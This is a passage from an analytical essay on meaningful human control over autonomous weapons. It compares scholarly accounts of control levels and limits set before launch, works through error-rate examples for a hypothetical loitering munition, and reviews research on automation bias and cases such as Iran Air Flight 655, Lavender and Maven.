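4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within the goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

In Sharkey's own version of the fourth level, the person has only a restricted time to veto the attack. The difference between the third and fourth levels matters most when an operator is distracted or overwhelmed, because at the third level nothing happens until the operator acts, while at the fourth the attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it.

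Amoroso and Tamburrini, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, think that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They start from three functions of control. It should act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. It should make it possible to hold someone accountable. It should also ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, including those of enemy soldiers. The last function rests on an argument about human dignity, so it would still be needed even if machines made fewer mistakes than people.

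They propose levels one and two as the default, with exceptions that states would agree on internationally. Each exception is a rule that if a mission has certain properties, a certain level of control is acceptable. The properties concern what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. If planners already know that a target exists and where it is, level three may be enough, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. Level three is also the minimum against human targets in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas, because someone has to check whether the enemy are wounded or surrendering. Level four is acceptable only for purely defensive systems such as Phalanx. If a weapon loiters, swarms or uses learned decision-making, the required level should move back towards one and two. Level five is incompatible with meaningful human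 control.

In one mode, the British Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has drawn. It cannot loiter, so the operator needs to be confident that the box contains targets before firing. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not allow it, because the missile still decides which objects to strike. They would allow a salvo of missiles that divides up a particular line of tanks an operator has identified, because the operator has already chosen every target. They add that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a human select the targets, after the autonomous version proved incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

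The rules are easier to apply than a general standard, but the levels show only who performs each step, not how well. An operator who picks from a list in two seconds is at level two, and may know less about the target than an operator at level three who spends five minutes on a single image. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to address this by requiring training and software that operators can understand. They concede that deep neural networks mostly fail the software requirement, and conclude that weapons that fail it are incompatible with meaningful control.

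### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues turn tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards. Their examples are automated cars and hiring software, but the properties apply equally well to weapons.

- The system has an explicit domain of use, defined by what it ought to do as well as what it can do, and stays within it.
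- The people and the software have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. In one failure of this kind, a driver believes that the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as being in control.
- People have both the ability and the authority to control the system. Nobody should have authority over something they are unable to do, or responsibility for something over which they have no authority.
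- Every action of the software has an explicit link to human decisions. People know at the time of a decision that they are responsible for it, and investigators can later work back from a result to the decisions behind it.

The third property is particularly useful for weapons because it rules out using an operator as a scapegoat. If an operator has two seconds to stop a strike but needs ten to understand the image, the operator's authority to stop the strike exceeds their ability to do so, and it would be wrong to hold them responsible.

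According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee that it is. Each property is a matter of degree, and the researchers do not specify how much of it a particular use requires.

### A loitering munition near a town

An example mission makes the differences between the accounts clearer. A commander has intelligence that three truck-mounted enemy air-defence radars are somewhere in 20 square kilometres of farmland beside a town. Their crews transmit for a few minutes and then move, sometimes into the streets. The commander sends one loitering munition with a single warhead to search for two hours. Its target profile combines the radar's signal with the outline of the truck, and contains nothing about people or buildings.

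The commander could send the munition without a radio link, give an operator a live image and the power to abort, or have the munition send images of possible targets and wait for the operator to choose one. The table gives the verdict each account seems to imply if the weapon is well tested and its users well trained. It also includes two positions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss. Mark Roorda argues that following NATO's targeting procedures before launch can preserve control. Peter Asaro insists that an operator must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens.

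| Account | No link | Operator can abort | Operator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roorda | Controlled, if planners followed the procedures | Controlled | Controlled |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled, if the commander knew enough about the area | Controlled | Controlled |
| Article 36 | Doubtful, given the town and the two hours | Probably controlled | Controlled |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Only if limits keep civilians out of danger | Controlled, if there is time to act | Controlled |
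| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Probably not controlled | Controlled, if there is time to act | Controlled |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not controlled | Not controlled | Controlled |
| Asaro | Not controlled | Not controlled | Controlled |

All the accounts accept the mission in which the operator chooses the target, provided the operator has enough time and information to make a real choice. They disagree about whether a decision before launch can replace one during the flight when the munition has no link to the operator. Suppose that after ninety minutes a radar crew drives its truck into the town, parks beside a clinic and starts transmitting. The commander would not want to attack there, but the munition would strike the truck just as it would in an empty field. The munition therefore fails to track the commander's reasons.

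Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would allow the commander to solve this problem by changing the conditions of use instead of the machine. They compare this to giving automated cars separate lanes so that the cars never meet cyclists. The munition could be prevented from striking within 500 metres of the town. This would protect the clinic but not people working in the fields, so the commander would still need good evidence that the fields were empty and would stay empty for two hours.

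Amoroso and Tamburrini are the strictest after Asaro, because the munition loiters, seeks targets of opportunity and flies near civilians. Under their rules, even a munition that found one truck and waited for approval would fall short, since approval is only level three. That seems too strict here, because choosing from a list of one truck is the same as approving it. Their refusal to accept a mere power to abort is easier to defend, because the strike would go ahead if the operator looked away.

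Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view, the weapon tracks the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and the attack is traceable to someone who understands it, so the weapon is under meaningful human control even though the attack is unlawful. They accept this result because they regard control as necessary for acceptable conduct but not sufficient. Their theory therefore does not support the premise that people will use their control lawfully.

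### Is the standard too vague?

Others share China's view that the concept is vague. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite critics who find it ill-defined, think it ignores how armed forces operate, or complain that it gives designers no concrete guidance.

Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed on what they required. The word "meaningful" was meant to show that states had not yet agreed. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the ambiguity has been constructive, because governments that could not agree on a definition of autonomy could still discuss what people ought to control.

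This is a good defence of the phrase as a starting point for negotiations, but not as a rule. Two states could both promise meaningful human control and still disagree about whether sending the munition without a link violates that promise. Fixed limits would be clearer, but 20 square kilometres of open sea would need different limits from the same area of suburb. If-then rules are a reasonable compromise, although states would have to agree on every exception.

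### Control and judgement

The American example of an operator who approves every strike by reflex is also an argument against using control as the standard at all. American officials also avoid the word "control" because it may suggest that a weapon must depend on constant human input, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020). Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a weapon's decision, from indirect control, which is the trust that people can place in how a weapon will perform. American policy relies mostly on indirect control, but it includes a form of direct control by requiring a weapon to stop or ask for input if it cannot complete an attack as intended.

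The objection is sound against a demand for mere control but much weaker against one for meaningful control, because Article 36 had already used the example of a reflexive button press in 2013 to explain why it added the word "meaningful". How often operators approve by reflex is a separate, empirical question.

Judgement is a reasoned decision about whether to use force, whereas control is the power to make a weapon act on that decision. The operator who presses the button whenever a light comes on has control without judgement. A commander might study the farmland carefully, launch the munition without a communications link and then learn that a school trip has arrived. The commander can judge that the attack should stop but cannot stop it. As Article 36 argues, the law requires human judgement about an attack, and people need some form of control to act on that judgement. The UN drafts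 of 2025 and 2026 therefore mention both.

### Attacks and single shots

Another objection is that the law does not require a person to control every shot. Article 36 agrees. It asks for control over each attack, and accepts that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects. The ICRC is stricter here because it counts each engagement as a separate attack.

Article 36 insists that an attack must be limited in space and time, because otherwise a commander could use the gains of a whole campaign to excuse unlawful strikes within it. Autonomous weapons make it more likely that "an attack" will be read this broadly, because they can move from one target to the next without a person making a new decision. Six munitions that strike a single column of tanks may be carrying out one attack, but not if they hunt across a province for a week. A person has to make a new legal judgement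 between attacks and have some means of acting on it.

Article 36 also uses this argument against relying on national weapons reviews alone. A review tests whether people could use a weapon lawfully in an attack. If lawyers stretch the meaning of "attack" to fit what the weapon can do, the weapon will pass more easily without being any safer.

The reply fully answers the objection to Article 36's own proposal. The objection is stronger against Asaro, who demands a decision close in time to each attack, because this would exclude some weapons that a commander could lawfully direct before launch. The reply also does not show that existing law requires meaningful human control. Article 36 (2014) said that an expectation of human control over when, where and how people use weapons is implicit in the law, but it had conceded a year earlier that no existing rule explicitly requires meaningful human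 control. A state that interprets "attack" broadly can therefore claim to obey the law while rejecting the standard, which is why the organisation wants a treaty.

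## Limits set before launch

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon chooses only a kind of target, not a place and a moment as a gunner firing an ordinary shell does. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) describes this as applying force to a "what" rather than a "where and when". The commander can still control the attack by limiting what the weapon may strike, where it may search, how long it stays active and how many times it may fire, and by choosing the situations in which to use it.

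### Three types of control measure

The most systematic account of these limits comes from Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They argue that people who use an autonomous weapon need "reasonable certainty" about its effects in the particular place where they use it. They sort the ways of achieving this into three types:

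- Controls on the weapon's parameters: the type of target, the area, the duration, the number and kind of munitions, and fail-safes that make the weapon shut down, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its bounds.
- Controls on the environment: using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- Controls through human-machine interaction: supervising the weapon during the attack and intervening if necessary. This is a narrower use of the term than China's, which covers the whole life of a weapon.

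Before launch, commanders set most of an autonomous weapon's parameters and determine much of the environment it will operate in. According to Boulanin and colleagues, armed forces already set strict parameters for every autonomous weapon in service. Crews of air-defence systems use radar and radio to keep civilian ships and aircraft out of the area while the system is active.

Experts at a 2019 workshop worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, and found no single combination of measures that suited them all. When one type of control is weak, others must compensate. If the enemy can jam the radio, the commander must rely more on a narrow target profile and a fail-safe. If dozens of missiles approach a ship at once, nobody can supervise each interception properly, so the crew need tighter limits on what the guns may engage and who else may be nearby. The longer a weapon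 operates, the narrower its target profile and search area should be.

The experts disagreed about whether better technology would make such limits unnecessary. Some thought that users would need less control over more sophisticated weapons. Others held that the law requires people to make judgements about each attack, however good the machine is. Both groups accepted that users should at least apply all three types of measure.

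### What a target profile matches

A target profile only approximates what the commander wants to hit. Article 36 illustrates this with mines. An anti-personnel mine that explodes under more than 10 kilograms will kill a child or a goat as well as an enemy soldier. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, because fewer things are that heavy. A profile based on the sound of a particular enemy ship may match almost nothing else.

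The commander needs to know what the weapon will attack besides its intended targets, but not its exact sensor settings. Testers therefore have to try the weapon on other objects too. If they test a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles, the commander will not know that it also attacks buses.

Machine learning makes it harder to set these limits, because software may mistake an object for a target when a person would see no resemblance. Moyes (2019), who also wrote *Target profiles*, proposes banning weapons whose target profiles come from machine learning if commanders do not know what triggers them. Like the ICRC's objection to opaque weapons, this could exclude some weapons that thorough testing had shown to be usable. But commanders cannot set sensible limits against errors that nobody has anticipated.

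Some engineers and officials hope to add profiles of things that a weapon must not strike. The weapon would attack a vehicle that matches its target profile unless, for example, it also detected an ambulance nearby. Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption that things are civilian unless evidence shows otherwise, because only listed objects would be protected. The list could also encourage fighters to misuse the red cross emblem. The objection is strong if commanders use the list to justify attacks they would otherwise not launch. If they use it as an extra precaution in an already lawful attack, it can only reduce the number of strikes.

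### How the search area changes the error rate

These limits can matter more than the software's accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. A group of munitions searches 10 square kilometres containing 40 civilian trucks and two military ones. The software assesses each truck once, mistaking 1% of civilian trucks for targets and recognising 90% of military ones. On average it will nominate 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 civilian trucks and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 military trucks for attack, so about 18% of its nominations will be wrong.

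The commander now widens the search to 200 square kilometres, which contain 800 civilian trucks and the same two military ones. The software will nominate eight civilian trucks and 1.8 military trucks on average, so about 82% of its nominations will be wrong, even though the classifier is as accurate as before. Engineers would have to cut the rate of false matches from 1% to 0.05% to bring the share of errors back to 18% through better software alone.

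Other limits also change the result. With the stricter profile in the table, the munitions mistake only 0.1% of civilian trucks for targets, but they also recognise only 50% of military ones. The last row is for munitions that stay longer, assess every truck ten times with independent errors, and nominate any truck that matches at least once.

| Invented mission | Civilian trucks nominated | Military trucks nominated | Share wrong |
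|---|---|---|---|
| 10 square km, one assessment | 0.4 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 200 square km, one assessment | 8 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 200 square km, stricter profile | 0.8 | 1 | 44% |
| 10 square km, ten assessments | 3.8 | 2 | 66% |

A limit on the number of engagements, by contrast, caps the damage but doesn't make any single strike more likely to hit a military target. If the commander sends only two munitions into the larger area, they can destroy at most two trucks. But if the munitions strike nominated trucks in random order, on average about 1.6 of those two will still be civilian.

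The calculation assumes that the error rates are fixed, although fog, dust or decoys could change them within minutes, and that no trucks enter or leave. It counts nominations rather than deaths, so it cannot show whether the harm to drivers and bystanders would be proportionate. The law does not set an acceptable percentage of errors. Even in the smaller area, there is about a one in three chance that the software will nominate at least one civilian truck, if the errors are independent.

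The drop in wrong nominations from 82% to 18% also depends on intelligence about where the military trucks are. If they could be anywhere in the 200 square kilometres and the commander picks 10 of those at random, the smaller area will contain only 0.1 military trucks on average. The software will then nominate an average of 0.09 military trucks and 0.4 civilian ones, so 82% of its nominations will again be wrong. The smaller area still protects civilians, because the munitions encounter fewer of them, but the mission will almost always fail.

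### Advance control directives

Commanders need a way to work out these limits and record their reasons. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" that a commander would prepare and sign before a weapon operates beyond human supervision. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

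The proposal is meant for operations that are too fast for people to follow or so slow that they lose focus. The commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow down a fast operation, such as a defence against a cyberattack, enough to examine each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that its few important moments came close together.

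The resulting directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions and limits the commander has authorised, and the legal rules that apply. It would also set out the commander's aims and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, safety procedures, how to recover damaged equipment, and what the weapon must record for later review. Senior officers would have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the weapon.

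For the truck mission, a directive could state the search area, the error rates, the weather in which testers measured them, and the source of the intelligence about the two military trucks. The directive would also help a weapon meet the tracing condition, because a signed document makes it harder for programmers or commanders to rely on unchecked assumptions.

Devitt acknowledges, however, considerable evidence that advance care directives in medicine have little connection with the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee every situation. She replies that an autonomous system can be confined to a few functions and is not subject to changes of mind. This does not address the system's surroundings, which are as hard to foresee in war as in illness. In her example, a sensor reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when it is pointed at cardboard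 cut-outs of wheels. A directive could forbid the mission in fog, but it could not list every trick an enemy might try.

Devitt also lets each state decide the legal and ethical limits. A commander could therefore still authorise a reckless attack, although the directive would show who authorised it and on what basis.

### When the limits no longer fit the situation

Limits set before launch protect civilians only while the commander's assumptions remain true. In the simplest failure, civilians enter the area after launch. A shorter mission makes this less likely, and a navy can often keep ships away from a stretch of sea for an hour. Keeping people off farmland or out of a town is harder. Armies have long put fences and warning signs around minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues conclude that these measures did not effectively reduce the danger to civilians. They think users must be able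 to supervise and deactivate a weapon wherever there is a clear risk that conditions will change.

Even if nobody unexpected arrives, the target profile may match civilian objects. Some of these matches are recognition errors that better software could prevent. In other cases the weapon recognizes the object correctly, and a stricter profile does not help, because a pickup truck may give the same readings whether or not soldiers are using it. The commander has to know that every matching object in the area is in military use and will remain so until the attack ends.

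Article 57 of Additional Protocol I imposes a duty to verify targets. The ICRC suggests that a commander must fulfil this duty completely before launching the weapon. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this is impossible when the weapon has to find the individual target. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is a military objective in law, and establishing which particular person or object is the target. The last step cannot happen until the weapon has found something, so part of the duty remains after activation.

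If Sari is right, even very tight limits cannot complete the verification, and either an operator or the weapon must finish it. The ICRC also holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Together, these positions would rarely allow a commander to send a weapon without a radio link against any target whose status depends on how it is used. The duty is only to do everything feasible, so a commander might argue that no further checks were feasible once the weapon was out of contact. But the commander chose a weapon that made those checks impossible, and Article 57 also covers the choice of weapons.

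### Should weapons have profiles of people?

The problem of changing status is most serious when the target is a person. Soldiers are lawful targets until they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. Civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and they regain their protection when they stop. These distinctions depend on what people are doing and what they intend, while a sensor records their shape, movement, heat and perhaps a rifle. In a 2019 policy note for Article 36, Maya Brehm argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to treat someone as a target, even combined with their clothing, gestures, height and location.

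A commander could try to solve this by using such a weapon only in an area that civilians have left. Brehm objects that anyone found there might be expected to prove that they are not a target, when the law requires the attacker to establish that they are. Clearing the area of civilians also does not protect enemy soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that limits on the weapon and its environment are unlikely to be enough when the weapon is used against people, and that a person would probably have to supervise or directly control it in every case.

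Article 36 and the ICRC want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. They argue partly from human dignity, and add that a weapon that kills whoever matches a pattern treats people as data, with nobody considering whether to spare the particular person. States set a precedent for this kind of rule when they banned anti-personnel mines but continued to allow anti-vehicle mines.

Tanks pose a difficulty for the moral argument, because a weapon that targets them by their shape also kills the crew without anyone considering them individually. Article 36 replies that objecting to profiles of people is different from objecting to every weapon that harms people. That distinction is real, but it may make little difference to the crew. The practical argument is more convincing, because a tank is a military objective by nature and a human figure is not. Even so, a crew can surrender while their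 tank still matches the profile, so a ban on profiles of people would not fully solve the problem.

### The military cost of tight limits

A commander might object that limits this tight defeat the purpose of the weapon. Armed forces want autonomous weapons because these weapons can find targets whose position is unknown, search for a long time, react faster than people and keep working when the radio fails. Each limit reduces one of these advantages. A very narrow profile has few uses and misses real targets. The stricter profile, for example, missed half the military trucks. A ban on profiles of people would rule out autonomous attacks on infantry in the open. And if the commander already knows that two enemy trucks are in a small, empty area, a piloted drone could probably destroy them.

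The reply is weak for weapons such as Phalanx, which are valuable for their speed and lose almost nothing when a crew limits them to incoming missiles. Commanders also have their own reasons to want limits, since an unpredictable weapon can hit friendly forces or waste ammunition on decoys. The robotic sentry guns that Boulanin and colleagues studied could detect and track targets by themselves but left the decision to fire to a person. The forces that used them evidently thought they were worth having without full autonomy.

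The reply is much stronger for weapons that search large areas for mobile targets. But in the invented mission over 200 square kilometres, the commander would expect four out of five nominations to be civilian trucks. Striking every nomination would be unlawful, so a limit that prevents it takes no legitimate advantage from the commander. The commander could also keep the large search area and have an operator examine each of the ten or so nominations before a munition strikes. That would preserve much of the weapon's usefulness if the radio link works and the operator can tell a military truck from a civilian one.

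## Human approval before each strike

People propose human approval of each strike more often than any other safeguard, and it looks like the obvious way to prevent indiscriminate attacks, though a weapon that waits for approval is not strictly autonomous.

In the invented truck mission over 200 square kilometres, about eight of every ten nominations were civilian trucks. If an operator rejects nine out of ten civilian trucks and approves nine out of ten military ones, the munitions will strike 0.8 civilian trucks and 1.6 military ones on average. The share of strikes that hit civilian trucks falls from 82% to 33%. This assumes that the software's nomination does not affect the operator's judgement, but experiments suggest that automated advice often affects people's judgement.

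### Automation bias and loss of situation awareness

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a farmer's truck because the software marked it as military. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. An operator might overlook a family walking beside a military truck because the software detects only vehicles.

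Reliable software can make people check less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has just approved 200 correct nominations has little reason to study the next one. More accurate software can still be safer, even if operators catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one program makes 50 wrong nominations and the operator catches 60% of them, while a better program makes ten and the operator catches only 20%. The first program leads to 20 wrongful strikes and the second to eight.

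An operator who does not trust the software too much can still approve a wrongful strike because they do not know what is going on around the target. Psychologists call this a loss of situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard account defines situation awareness as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A drone crew that has followed a truck for an hour may have seen it deliver bread to two villages and can guess that it is heading for a third. An operator who receives only one cropped image of the truck cannot tell what it has been doing or where it is likely to go. When software takes over the search, operators no longer do the work through which crews used to learn about the target, and warning them against trusting machines does not give them that knowledge.

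### Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment

Most experiments on automation bias have used small American samples and civilian tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) tested 9,016 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

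After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

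People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how this depended on a person's background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after advice from an algorithm was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Familiarity alone (how much people had heard or read about AI) had a larger effect. As it increased, the chance rose from 19% to 29% and then fell to 22%. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

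If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make operators more likely to defer to it. But the evidence for automation bias is weaker than it looks, because switching includes changing a wrong answer to a right one, as good advice should lead people to do. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow software that experts have tested extensively. Background in AI explained very little of the variation between participants, and few of them scored near the top of the index. Only 25 of the 9,016 answered both of its knowledge questions correctly.

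### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To isolate automation bias, they looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the image was enough to find the right answer. When an algorithm recommended a wrong answer in these rounds, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%.

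The cadets got 77% of their practice answers right, against 52% for the civilians, but the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI. The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets had also chosen to attend a military academy and to take part in the survey, and they took it three years after the civilians, when people had much more experience of AI.

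The 8.3% rate counts only cadets who changed their minds. It leaves out those who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm, though their errors would be just as dangerous to a civilian in the truck. Suppose that cadets' first answers in these rounds were wrong 23% of the time, as they were in practice. Together with the 8.3% who were talked out of a right answer, this would mean that about three in ten pieces of wrong advice ended in a wrong final answer.

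Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials in both groups, and conclude that mistrust of algorithms was more common than excessive trust. The 45% figure is poor evidence of mistrust. It appears to include everyone whose first answer already agreed with the advice, because the totals match the number of all the easier rounds with an algorithm.

### Simulated drone strikes

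Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference in a task closer to approving a strike. Participants saw eight aerial images in succession, for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, after which they could change their answer and had to decide whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

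In the first experiment, 135 people reversed their identifications in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after disagreement this fell to 53.8%. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed 67.3% of their answers, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since people reversed 65.1% of their answers even with a version that gave its verdict in a text box.

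These rates probably overstate the danger in one respect. Participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and the first change is the one that does harm when an operator approves strikes. The task also tested memory of a symbol rather than the ability to recognise a target, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it does not resemble military procedure. In another respect, the rates may be too low, because participants committed to an answer before they heard from the robot, whereas an operator who receives a nomination usually sees the software's answer first.

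Suppose that the operator in the truck mission can still recognise nine out of ten trucks of each kind, but gives way to the software in 60% of the cases where they disagree with it. The munitions will then strike 5.1 civilian trucks and 1.7 military ones on average. This means that 75% of the strikes will be wrong, and most of the benefit of approval will be lost.

### Advice about acceptable deaths

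Approving a strike can also require judging how many civilian deaths a military gain would justify. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser in a command simulation for three months. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. At the end, the cadets chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers. Saving the soldiers led to the fewest total deaths, about four million instead of six million.

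The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice, and the proportion was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot (49%) or a person (48%). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice.

Tossell and colleagues did not include a group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because someone asked them twice. But the results were similar for robot and human advisers, and in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment people switched most often after advice from a well-trained human analyst. Adding a second officer may therefore not fix approval, because an officer who sees that the first has approved a strike may defer to that colleague just as the first deferred to the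 software.

### Measuring the operator's contribution

Even an operator with no bias at all may contribute little to the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this contribution. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an event has possible outcomes with probabilities p, its entropy in bits is

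H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. Let Z be the system's final action, to strike or not, and let Y be the software's classification of the object. The human share of causal responsibility is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The ratio is the uncertainty about whether the system will strike a given object once we know how the software classified it, divided by the uncertainty before we know the classification. It is zero if the classification always determines the outcome, in which case the operator adds nothing, and one if the outcome is independent of the classification.

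Suppose software examines 1,000 objects and nominates 200. The operator studies each nomination, approves 196, refuses four, and cannot add targets. The system strikes 19.6% of all objects, which gives H(Z) = 0.714 bits. Once the nominations are known, no uncertainty remains about the 800 other objects, while each nomination has a 2% chance of refusal, which has an entropy of 0.141 bits. Averaged over all the objects, the remaining uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.141 = 0.028 bits, and the human share is 0.028 / 0.714, or about 4%. The operator formally approved all 196 strikes, but anyone who knew the software's output could have predicted almost every decision.

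Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon whose operator knows exactly how good the software is and makes the best possible use of its advice. In their example, a fifth of the objects are targets. The human share falls below 20% if the software is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good. The operator in this model defers because the software is usually right, not because of automation bias. Training people to be more sceptical would therefore make their decisions worse, unless they also had something to contribute. The share rises when the operator and the designers disagree about how serious different errors are. An operator who cares more than the designers about avoiding civilian deaths, for example, has a reason to overrule even accurate software.

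The researchers conclude that a general demand for a human in the loop is misleading because it doesn't specify how much the human contributes. They are right, but an operator with a small share can still be useful. In the numerical example, the four nominations the operator refused may have been the only civilian vehicles among the 200. The operator would then have prevented every wrongful strike, even with a share of 4%. An operator who refused four nominations at random would also have a share of 4%, and one who tossed a coin over each nomination would have a share of 43%. The ratio measures how far the outcome depends on something other than the software, whether that is sound judgment or chance.

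The model also leaves out time. Douer and Meyer find no difference between an operator who must approve each strike and one who can only veto it, because both make the same decision with the same information. This omits the main advantage of requiring approval, which is that a strike does not go ahead if the operator is distracted.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could track aircraft and guide missiles to them, but people identified the target and decided to fire. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

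The US Navy's investigation supports a slightly weaker claim. The ship's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a military code. Aegis had the right data, but the crew had to interpret it, with only about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch of the missiles.

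The crew made the opposite error to automation bias by trusting their own mistaken picture over correct information from the machine. The case is therefore good evidence that a human decision is not a safeguard in itself, but weaker evidence against human approval, where a strike requires both a nomination from the software and the consent of a person. If Aegis had been able to classify the flight as civilian, and the crew had been unable to fire unless it classified the target as hostile, the airliner would probably have survived. But under that rule a ship would also be defenceless when its software failed to recognise a real attack, and few navies would accept that.

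### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on a system called Lavender, which the Israeli army had used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man.

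If that account is accurate, the speed of the check was only part of the problem. The likely error was marking a man who was not a fighter, and the officers could not catch that error by confirming that the target was a man. Spending an hour on the same check would not have prevented more wrongful strikes.

The army denied the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. They rely on a later *Washington Post* investigation, and believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

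These accounts disagree about how long analysts spent, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without the army's records. But even the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer is not very reassuring. If commanders set a threshold at which they expect one target in ten to be wrong, analysts who follow the procedure will approve wrongful strikes even if they have no automation bias. Better training for analysts would not correct this, because the failure would lie in the orders.

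### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other intelligence to identify targets, in the war it and Israel fought against Iran in 2026. Kahn and colleagues cite a March 2026 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson, which said that US Central Command used Maven extensively and that senior commanders received information for their decisions within minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. The researchers consider such software a key part of how American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

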